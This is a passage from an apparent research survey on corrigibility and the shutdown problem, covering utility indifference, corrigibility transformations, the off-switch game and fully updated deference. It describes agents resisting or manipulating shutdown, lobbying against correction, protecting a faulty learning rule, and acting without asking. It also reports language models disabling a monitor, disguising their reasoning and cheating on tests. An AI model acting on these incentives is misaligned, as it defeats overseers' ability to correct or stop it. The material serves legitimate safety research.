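A different failure comes from the formula's conditioning on "no press". Suppose that nobody else will press the shutdown button, and that the agent's normal function is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. "No press" would then imply heads, so the agent builds the arm because doing so raises E(u | no press, a) to 10.

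The arm shuts the agent down after tails, and the agent then receives compensation as if the coin had landed heads, though heads is no more likely than before. An agent could justify almost any gamble this way, by arranging for the button to be pressed after every outcome except the best one. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to behaving destructively after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to interfere with people who tended to shut it down after good luck.

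Soares and colleagues think this failure may be fixable. They compare it to evidential decision theory, in which an agent may choose an act because the act would be good news. One possible fix is to have the agent ask what would have happened without the press, instead of what is likely given that no press occurred. Armstrong's wire seems to work this way. A random blockage is no more likely after heads than after tails, so the agent learns nothing about the coin from it. If the arm sends the signal after tails, the agent calculates its compensation knowing that the coin landed tails, and receives 0.

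### An indifferent agent that guards its own function

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, replied that indifference need not make an agent careless about its own utility function. He attributed Soares and colleagues' conclusion partly to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. His own model places it inside the world, where the agent or anything else might change it.

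The test case is a simulated car factory. An agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until the public presses a button, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after six steps. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero when it received no compensation, but never lobbied when it was compensated.

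The compensated agent also refused edits that would have changed its behaviour after the press. The subtracted term equals the score that a faithful agent would achieve after the press, which is 10 per step from electric cars. If an edit made the agent go on building petrol cars, the agent would score −20 per step, and the term would still subtract 10. The edit would therefore lower the agent's total, so the agent avoids it.

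The indifferent agent can fail to protect its tools. In one simulation, a process will disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could stop it early on by building one car fewer, but does not. Losing the tools would also lower a faithful agent's score, so the subtracted term falls along with the actual score and the loss cancels out of the total. In another simulation, the agent interrupts its work just before the press to improve a petrol line that it will never use.

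To fix the problem with tools, Holtman adds a large penalty for any situation in which a faithful agent could no longer do reasonably well after the button press. The agent then protects electric car production and does not build a second petrol line that nobody can stop. It might still build an unstoppable factory for petrol engines, because its utility function after the press counts only finished cars.

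The agent protects its own function, but it will agree to a change if offered enough in return. It agreed to remove its compensation term in return for six extra petrol cars, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, it required about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that such a heavy penalty could lead an agent to devote large resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to edit it.

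### Steering, learning and neither

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three things a designer would want from a switch between utility functions. The agent should not want to prevent the switch, should not want to cause it, and should want to preserve the switching mechanism. Armstrong's indifferent agent meets only the first two conditions. A value learner may meet only the third, because it protects its learning rule but may try to control the evidence the rule receives.

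Cake or Death illustrates the difference numerically. Suppose an indifferent agent starts with a fixed half-and-half mixture of the cake and death functions, and the programmer's answer is the signal to change. If the agent never asks, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5.

| What happens | Value learner's score | Indifferent agent's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| It does not ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |
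| It asks and hears "cake" | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| It asks and hears "death" | 3 | 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

The value learner will give up as much as 0.5 to hear an answer it can't predict, or to avoid one it knows will be "cake". The indifferent agent would not give up even 0.01 to ask or to avoid asking. Its line on the graph of learning against steering in *Learning values versus indifference* is flat, without the slope that made steering worthwhile or the gap that made learning worthwhile.

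The indifferent agent therefore depends on other people to send the signal. If nobody does, it causes three deaths and has no incentive to check. Its later values may also depend on trivial conveniences. A child built this way, who started with an equal mixture of the banker's and doctor's functions, would never give up a point to ask its mother. But if its father were slightly nearer, it would ask him for that reason alone and adopt whichever function he named.

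The two agents are also stable in different senses. A value learner maximises one composite utility function throughout, whereas an indifferent agent works for u and then for v, possibly undoing its earlier work. For the indifferent agent, only the expected total stays the same across the change.

Armstrong's paper suggests adding a separate preference for learning to an indifferent agent. The agent would then no longer be fully indifferent, but he expects a designer to be able to calculate how far it would depart from indifference.

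### Leaving future changes out of the plan

An agent can also accept changes without compensation if it plans as though they will never happen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that always judges the future by its current reward function, and chooses each action as if it would keep that function and control all its later actions. When the function changes, the agent plans with the new one in the same way.

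In the paper's world of rocks and diamonds, an agent that judges the future by its current utility function, but foresees that the user will correct that function, will avoid the user, as Omohundro's argument predicts. An agent that ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor alters its own utility function. If its route to the rocks goes past the user, it accepts the correction and starts collecting diamonds.

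The same reasoning made the "ignorant" chess program indifferent to edits, including damaging ones. Here the designer wants that indifference, but the risk of damage remains. The paper advises designers to choose based on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its utility function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

The guarantee depends on assumptions like those behind the paper's other two designs. Even when they hold, the agent does not prepare for a new goal. It might use up something the new goal will need, much as the indifferent agent gives up later value for a small gain now. A value learner does better here because it can plan for several possible utility functions at once.

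The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates an action's worth by assuming the best choices will follow, may naturally ignore future changes to the agent's values. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the choices the agent actually makes next, may take those changes into account.

The paper proposes combining this approach with an uninfluenceable learning rule. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace the learning process with one that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to interfere.

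### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a way to turn almost any goal into a version that accepts changes. The paper calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by avoiding updates.

The construction has four steps:

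- The designer lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that each action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
- The agent predicts how much reward each action would eventually earn by the original goal if it refused updates.
- The agent receives this prediction as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses. It gives no weight to later rewards.
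- The agent receives a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts updates.

In symbols, the reward for an action a in state s is

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \ \text{ if the agent accepts updates}$$

and the same without δ if it refuses. Q is the predicted total reward under the original goal.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 after the detour, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 1.

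| Route | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Button first | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, an agent that could not refuse shutdown would make the detour, because 8 is more than 5. Being able to refuse without penalty removes the reason for the detour, and the bonus then leads the agent to accept shutdown. Refusal has the same role as Armstrong's blocked signal, because both give the agent credit for what it would have achieved under its old goal if the change had failed.

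Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by the original goal as it did before. The proof requires that the original goal not include its own survival as an end in itself, and that other people and systems not treat the agent differently because of its goal. To cover the creation of other agents, Hudson adds a penalty for building any that would resist updates, large enough to outweigh anything the original goal could gain. This answers the objection about helpers in a simplified model where the designer can list every action that creates such an agent. Hudson leaves a general definition for later work.

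The first experiment used small neural networks trained on a grid with a tile that requested shutdown 90 per cent of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 or 92 per cent of tests, depending on whether a second, unofficial shutdown tile was active. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10 per cent, and those of them that could not refuse shutdown usually disabled the tile. In a second experiment, in which agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but agents passed up ripe fruit to trigger updates.

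Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. Including the transformed version of the goal in the instructions reduced this to 1 per cent, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 90 per cent of the time, as expected, because the transformation does not improve the original goal. The models could therefore follow a corrigible goal described in their instructions. Hudson expects training to instil such a goal more robustly, but has not tested this on language models.

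Like indifference, the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to keep the update channel in working order, because it ranks actions by what they would achieve if the agent refused updates. Hudson notes that it does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel causes the agent at least a small loss. An agent might also block an update as a side effect of something else, or do serious harm before anyone asks it to stop.

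## When the fixed learning rule is wrong

An indifferent agent accepts shutdown because its designer has compensated it for the utility it would lose. A value learner might accept shutdown without compensation, because it knows that it may be wrong about what to value. If well-informed people try to shut it down, it is probably about to do something that would score badly by the correct utility function. Letting them shut it down should then raise its expected score.

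### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure how much utility, U, a certain action would bring her. It has three options:

- Act at once without her approval, for example by disabling the off switch. This yields U.
- Propose the action and wait. She either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
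- Switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two options. With a rational human it comes to

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\bigr\}$$

The left term is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off instead of waiting, and the right term is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the hotel example, where a booking is worth between −40 and 60, the terms are 0.6 × 30 = 18 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once.

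The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's decision depends on U. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so it waits only if it is sure that the human will decide correctly. A human who presses the switch at random gives the robot no information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike.

Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

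$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

- π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly this probability rises as U increases.
- C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess.

If the human decides by tossing a coin, π′ is 0 everywhere and P(C) is one half. A robot that expects 10 from the action expects to lose 5 by waiting for her decision. The incentive to wait grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's reliability. In one of the paper's examples, a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Only the car knows what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

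A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on how accurate an agent's uncertainty is and what other information it can get.

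### Avoiding shutdown in order to learn

The "problem of fully updated deference" develops this limitation into a general objection. It comes from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains it for a wider audience. The objection starts by granting the premises of the case for deference:

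1. The agent has several candidate utility functions, say U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>3</sub>, and no single outcome is nearly the best by all of them.
2. The agent believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is correct. Whichever it is, people left to themselves will bring about outcomes that do fairly well by it.
3. The agent has started to act on U<sub>1</sub> when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. By premise 2, this is evidence against U<sub>1</sub>. Suppose it rules out U<sub>1</sub> and leaves the other two equally likely.

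The agent now has five obvious options, listed in the first five rows of the table below. All the numbers are invented. Each function assigns 1 to its own best outcome and 0 to the best outcomes of the others, and human control scores 0.7 whichever function is correct.

| Option | If U<sub>2</sub> is correct | If U<sub>3</sub> is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0 |
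| Switch to U<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch to U<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Act on the 50–50 estimate, doing half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave people in control | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn all it can, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If these five were the only options, the agent would shut down. It would do so even if it thought people were much worse than itself at getting what they want, as long as they scored above 0.5. With ten equally likely candidates, a guess would be worth only 0.1, so the agent would defer to people even if they scored somewhat lower.

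This advantage disappears in the last row. People were worth deferring to because they knew which function was correct, but by premise 2 the agent can learn this by watching or questioning them. It can then pursue the correct function more effectively than they could. Even before the agent has learned anything, the prospect of learning later gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

The conclusion depends on how much the agent expects to gain by learning first. An agent that learned slowly or planned badly might expect only 0.6, and it would then still shut down. Deference based on uncertainty may therefore work for weak agents and fail as they become more capable, which would make tests on weak agents misleading.

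### Could the agent believe that it cannot learn?

A designer might try to remove the last option by making the agent believe that it will never learn from observation whether U<sub>2</sub> or U<sub>3</sub> is correct. This conflicts with premise 2. If people would behave differently depending on which function was correct, the agent can use their behaviour as evidence.

Suppose instead that people would behave the same way under both functions, and that this behaviour scored 0.7 by each. Watching them would teach the agent nothing, but a capable agent could follow the same course of action, or probably a better one, without handing over control. If the agent's uncertainty had no connection with human behaviour, the agent would have no reason to defer and would act on its average of the candidates, as it did when the coin and its box were destroyed.

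In practice there are limits to what an agent can learn by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines the case where every action that is best under a person's true goal is also best under another goal. Suppose that only one action is best under the true goal, two are best under the other, and the person picks at random between equally good actions. An agent that considers the two goals equally likely and sees the person take the shared action should raise the probability of the true goal from one half to

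$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac23$$

That one observation cannot make the agent certain, however rational the person is. An agent that could also ask questions, or watch the person make other choices, would usually learn more. This kind of limit might lower the 0.95 in the table, but the agent would defer only if that figure fell below 0.7.

### Protecting a bad rule

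Learning first does no harm if the agent ends up with the right utility function. But the designers may have made a mistake that would lead the agent's learning rule to the wrong one even with all the evidence it could ever collect. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. Its programmers try to shut it down, arguing that only they know the colour and that a future they controlled would contain plenty of it. The agent asks them what their favourite colour is, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

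This agent is uncertain about its utility function and learns from people, but what it learns does not bring it closer to what they want. Its uncertainty affects what it does until it has asked about the colour. But it responds to attempts to correct it much like an agent that wanted red paperclips from the start. If its designers can predict where the rule will lead, a sufficiently capable agent can too, and will plan accordingly.

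The same applies to attempts to repair the learning rule itself, because the agent's reason for protecting the rule does not depend on whether the rule is good. The figures here are again invented.

| What happens to the rule | Score by the agent's present composite function | Score by what people actually want |
|---|---|---|
| The bad rule stays | 0.95 | 0 |
| The designers install a correct rule | 0.1 | 0.95 |

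The agent therefore resists the repair. A fixed rule makes a value learner stable, but that stability is only as desirable as the rule. The agent may refuse every correction about the paperclips even if it will accept any number about the colour.

Astral Codex Ten adds that the same reasoning would apply if the agent's final utility function differed from the human one by only 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. This seems too strong as a general claim. Two functions can disagree about many outcomes and still agree on the best one available, in which case the agent has no reason to resist repair. Resisting may also lose the agent more than it gains. If the agent expected a score of 0.95 with its own rule and 0.94 with the repaired one, it would not resist in a way that lowered its score by 0.02. But a very capable agent might be able to resist at almost no loss, so designers cannot rely on such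 losses to deter it.

### Uncertainty about the rule itself

If uncertainty about utility functions is not enough, one could try making the agent uncertain about its learning rule as well. It would then have a pool of possible rules, R, and a probability for each. Its probability for a utility function U after a history h would be

$$P'(U \mid h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,P(U \mid R, h)$$

P(R | h) is the probability that R is the correct rule given the history, and P(U | R, h) is the probability that R assigns to U. Once the designer has specified both, the right-hand side depends only on U and h, so it is just a larger learning rule that contains the others.

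Suppose a user keeps buying cigarettes but says he wants to quit. One learning rule infers values from what people do, and assigns a probability of 0.9 that he values smoking. Another infers them from what people say on reflection, and assigns 0.2. An agent that considers both rules equally likely assigns 0.55. If later evidence makes it three times as confident in the second rule as in the first, its estimate becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. An agent with a single rule that assigned 0.55 and then 0.375 after the same histories would behave identically.

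The larger rule lets the agent recover from a mistake that its designers anticipated, provided that a correct rule is in the pool and the evidence favours it. The agent cannot recover if every rule in the pool is wrong, or if P(R | h) assigns too much probability to wrong rules given the evidence. Designers who discovered such a fault would want to change P(R | h), and the agent would resist this for the same reasons as before. Adding uncertainty about P(R | h) produces an even larger fixed rule with the same problem.

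The designers really want the agent to hold a more unusual belief, that even the conclusion it reaches after seeing all the evidence will be worse than what people would do without it. It is hard to make this belief last, because an agent normally treats news of its own errors as more evidence, corrects its conclusion and then trusts the corrected version. A similar difficulty arises in Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you he will be waiting in whichever of two cities you choose to be in tomorrow. Once you choose one city, you have a reason to switch to the other. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but nobody has yet turned the idea into a workable design for an agent that accepts shutdown.

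### An error in the assumed reward

A learning rule can fail in much simpler ways. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that may have a wrong sign in its model of what the human wants. The robot can follow or ignore the human's orders. The reward for one action depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is known only to the human. Nine times in ten, the robot has the correct formula for this reward, 2 − 52θ. Otherwise it has 2 + 52θ and does not suspect an error.

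| Action | True reward if θ = 0 | True reward if θ = 1 | Faulty robot's figure if θ = 0 | Faulty robot's figure if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. It is as uncertain about θ as the sound robot, but it assigns the risky action a higher reward in both cases, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice. The true reward for θ = 1 is not among the possibilities it considers. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human orders.

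Carey then adds a shutdown command in several ways:

| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Outcome for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the command | Ignores it | Always a negative average |
| The designer hard-codes obedience at one point on the risky path | Shuts down | An average of 0.9 is possible |
| As above, but the robot can go round that point | Goes round it | Always a negative average |
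| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0, because the sound robot shuts down too |

She gets the 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The sound robot earns 1 and the faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Carey also tries a simple form of indifference, which works if bypassing the point leaves the robot slightly worse off but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

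These examples do not contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot updates correctly from a correct model. Carey argues that designers want an off switch for exactly the cases where this assumption fails. Carey chose the numbers to make the failure as clear as possible, so they are not evidence of how often real errors would have this effect. But Carey expects that a wrong prior, or a wrong rate of discounting the future, could cause similar failures.

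An earlier proposal has the robot check its own model by obeying every order for a fixed period and testing whether the model predicts those orders. If the model fails, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Carey replies with a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. To this robot, the human seems to choose the same action every time, so its model predicts every order and passes the test. The robot then always performs the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, this robot could ignore shutdown commands permanently.

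Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The value learner would also need to have no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it, even if its prior or reward function were wrong. Carey thinks such a system could exist within the CIRL framework but does not provide one.

### Dropping other assumptions of the game

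In their analysis of imperfect humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a bell-shaped belief and used a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps the robot's model correct but allows any belief and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

The original game also assumes that asking the user a question does not itself lower her utility. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. When the assistant in the hotel example was 90 per cent sure that the user wanted the booking, asking first gained only 0.5. If asking lowered her utility by more than that, perhaps by interrupting her, the assistant would book without asking.

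Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, an assistant helps a user delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code for the job is either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The user sees only the version and the assistant sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

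| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant has no goals apart from hers, under the best policy the assistant acts without asking her half the time.

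Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In another version of the game, there are three operating systems, and the user at first cannot tell two of them apart. While she can't, the best policy is for the assistant to always ask. Once she can, the pair can run the code in every situation except the most harmful one, but only if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

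Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the user may be wrong even if it gives her a higher payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, perhaps including having the final say. They also prove that if the user knows nothing relevant that the assistant does not know, there is an optimal policy under which the assistant never asks. An agent that first learns everything people know about its values is in this position. If the user instead knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal policy under which the assistant always asks.

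Neth drops three assumptions: that the agent maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update correctly, and that people's answers reveal their actual preferences. Dropping the third also shows how much depends on the agent's prior. The assistant that was 90 per cent sure would still defer if up to about 1.2 per cent of answers were misleading. If the range of values is −1 to 99, so that it is 99 per cent sure, the same calculation gives a limit of about one answer in 10,000. Designers made agents uncertain so that they would not have to specify a reward function exactly, but Neth argues that they now have to specify a prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

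Making the agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers would not help, because it needs an accurate model of people for many other tasks. Neth describes a dilemma between strong assumptions, which give strong guarantees about agents that may never exist, and weak assumptions, which cover realistic agents but guarantee very little.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) drops the assumption that there is only one machine. Two agents play a game in which each can always ask a human for supervision. In one case, an agent defends itself against an adversary, and the paper works out what the defender must believe about the game and the human's rationality before it will ask for supervision.

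### The case for relying on uncertainty

If the rule does lead to the right ideal target, the agent's resistance benefits people. In the invented figures above, an agent with the right rule is worth 0.95 to them if it avoids shutdown and 0.7 if it does not, so they would lose 0.25 by pressing the switch. But they may not know whether the rule is right. If a wrong rule leads to an outcome worth 0 to them, the rule must have at least a 74 per cent chance of being right before an agent that always resists is better for them than one they always shut down. If a wrong rule leads to −10, the required chance rises to about 98 per cent. An agent that deferred would be better still, because people could leave it running whenever they were confident in it.

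Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", defended the approach in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Some critics say that a rule for learning human values just moves the problem up a level, because someone has to get the rule right. Russell replied that if someone is asked to work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, writing down a correct algorithm for square roots instead is real progress, even though someone has to get the algorithm right. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he argued that nobody knows such a rule, and that an agent that learns the wrong function is no easier to shut down than one that was given that function directly.

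Russell also maintained that the agent would eventually let itself be shut off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He asked critics to consider an agent that starts from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and converges gradually. This partly answers the paperclip example. An agent that still gave some probability to "people want no paperclips at all" would count their screams as strong evidence for it, and would change course long before it had settled on red. But the answer depends on the prior including the correct function, which the prior of Carey's faulty robot did not. It also depends on the agent interpreting the screams correctly, which it would fail to do if it took them to be about the colour.

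The comparison between 0.7 and 0.95 may also underestimate human control. After shutting the agent down, people would probably not carry on unaided, since they could repair it or build a better one to help them. If the agent expected that outcome to score 0.97 by the correct utility function, it would shut down. Such a high score is plausible when the fault is in the agent's planning or factual beliefs, because a repaired version would pursue the same ideal target with fewer mistakes. It is much less plausible when the fault is in the learning rule. By the bad rule's standards, a repaired agent would pursue the wrong goal, and do so more effectively than unaided people could, so the prospect of repair might even strengthen the agent's resistance.

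An agent might also care about obedience for its own sake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between complying with an order and trying to avoid it, even if everything afterwards is the same. A value learner can represent this, because the histories it scores include any orders people gave. If disobeying a shutdown order subtracted 0.3 under every candidate, learning first would be worth 0.65 in the earlier table, and the agent would shut down. The designer would have to make the deduction large enough, and define "order" and "disobey" well enough that the agent could not obey the definitions while defeating their purpose.

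Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, gives the agent five separate objectives: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Waiting has more weight than anything the agent could gain on the other objectives by acting without approval, so the agent still waits after it has learned everything people know. Nayebi describes this as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and proves that small errors in learning the objectives lead to only a small probability of failure.

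*The Veto Variable* mentions a different approach by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral between longer and shorter futures. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine acts on a person's preferences without fully knowing them. The machine also has an explicit option to block the shutdown command.

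Nayebi's design still has a fixed standard that could be wrong. The designer hard-codes the five objectives and their weights, and the agent receives a penalty for changing them or getting people to change them. Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the formal requirements for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. The guarantee of a benefit depends on people shutting the agent down whenever they have reason to expect its action would do more harm than stopping it.
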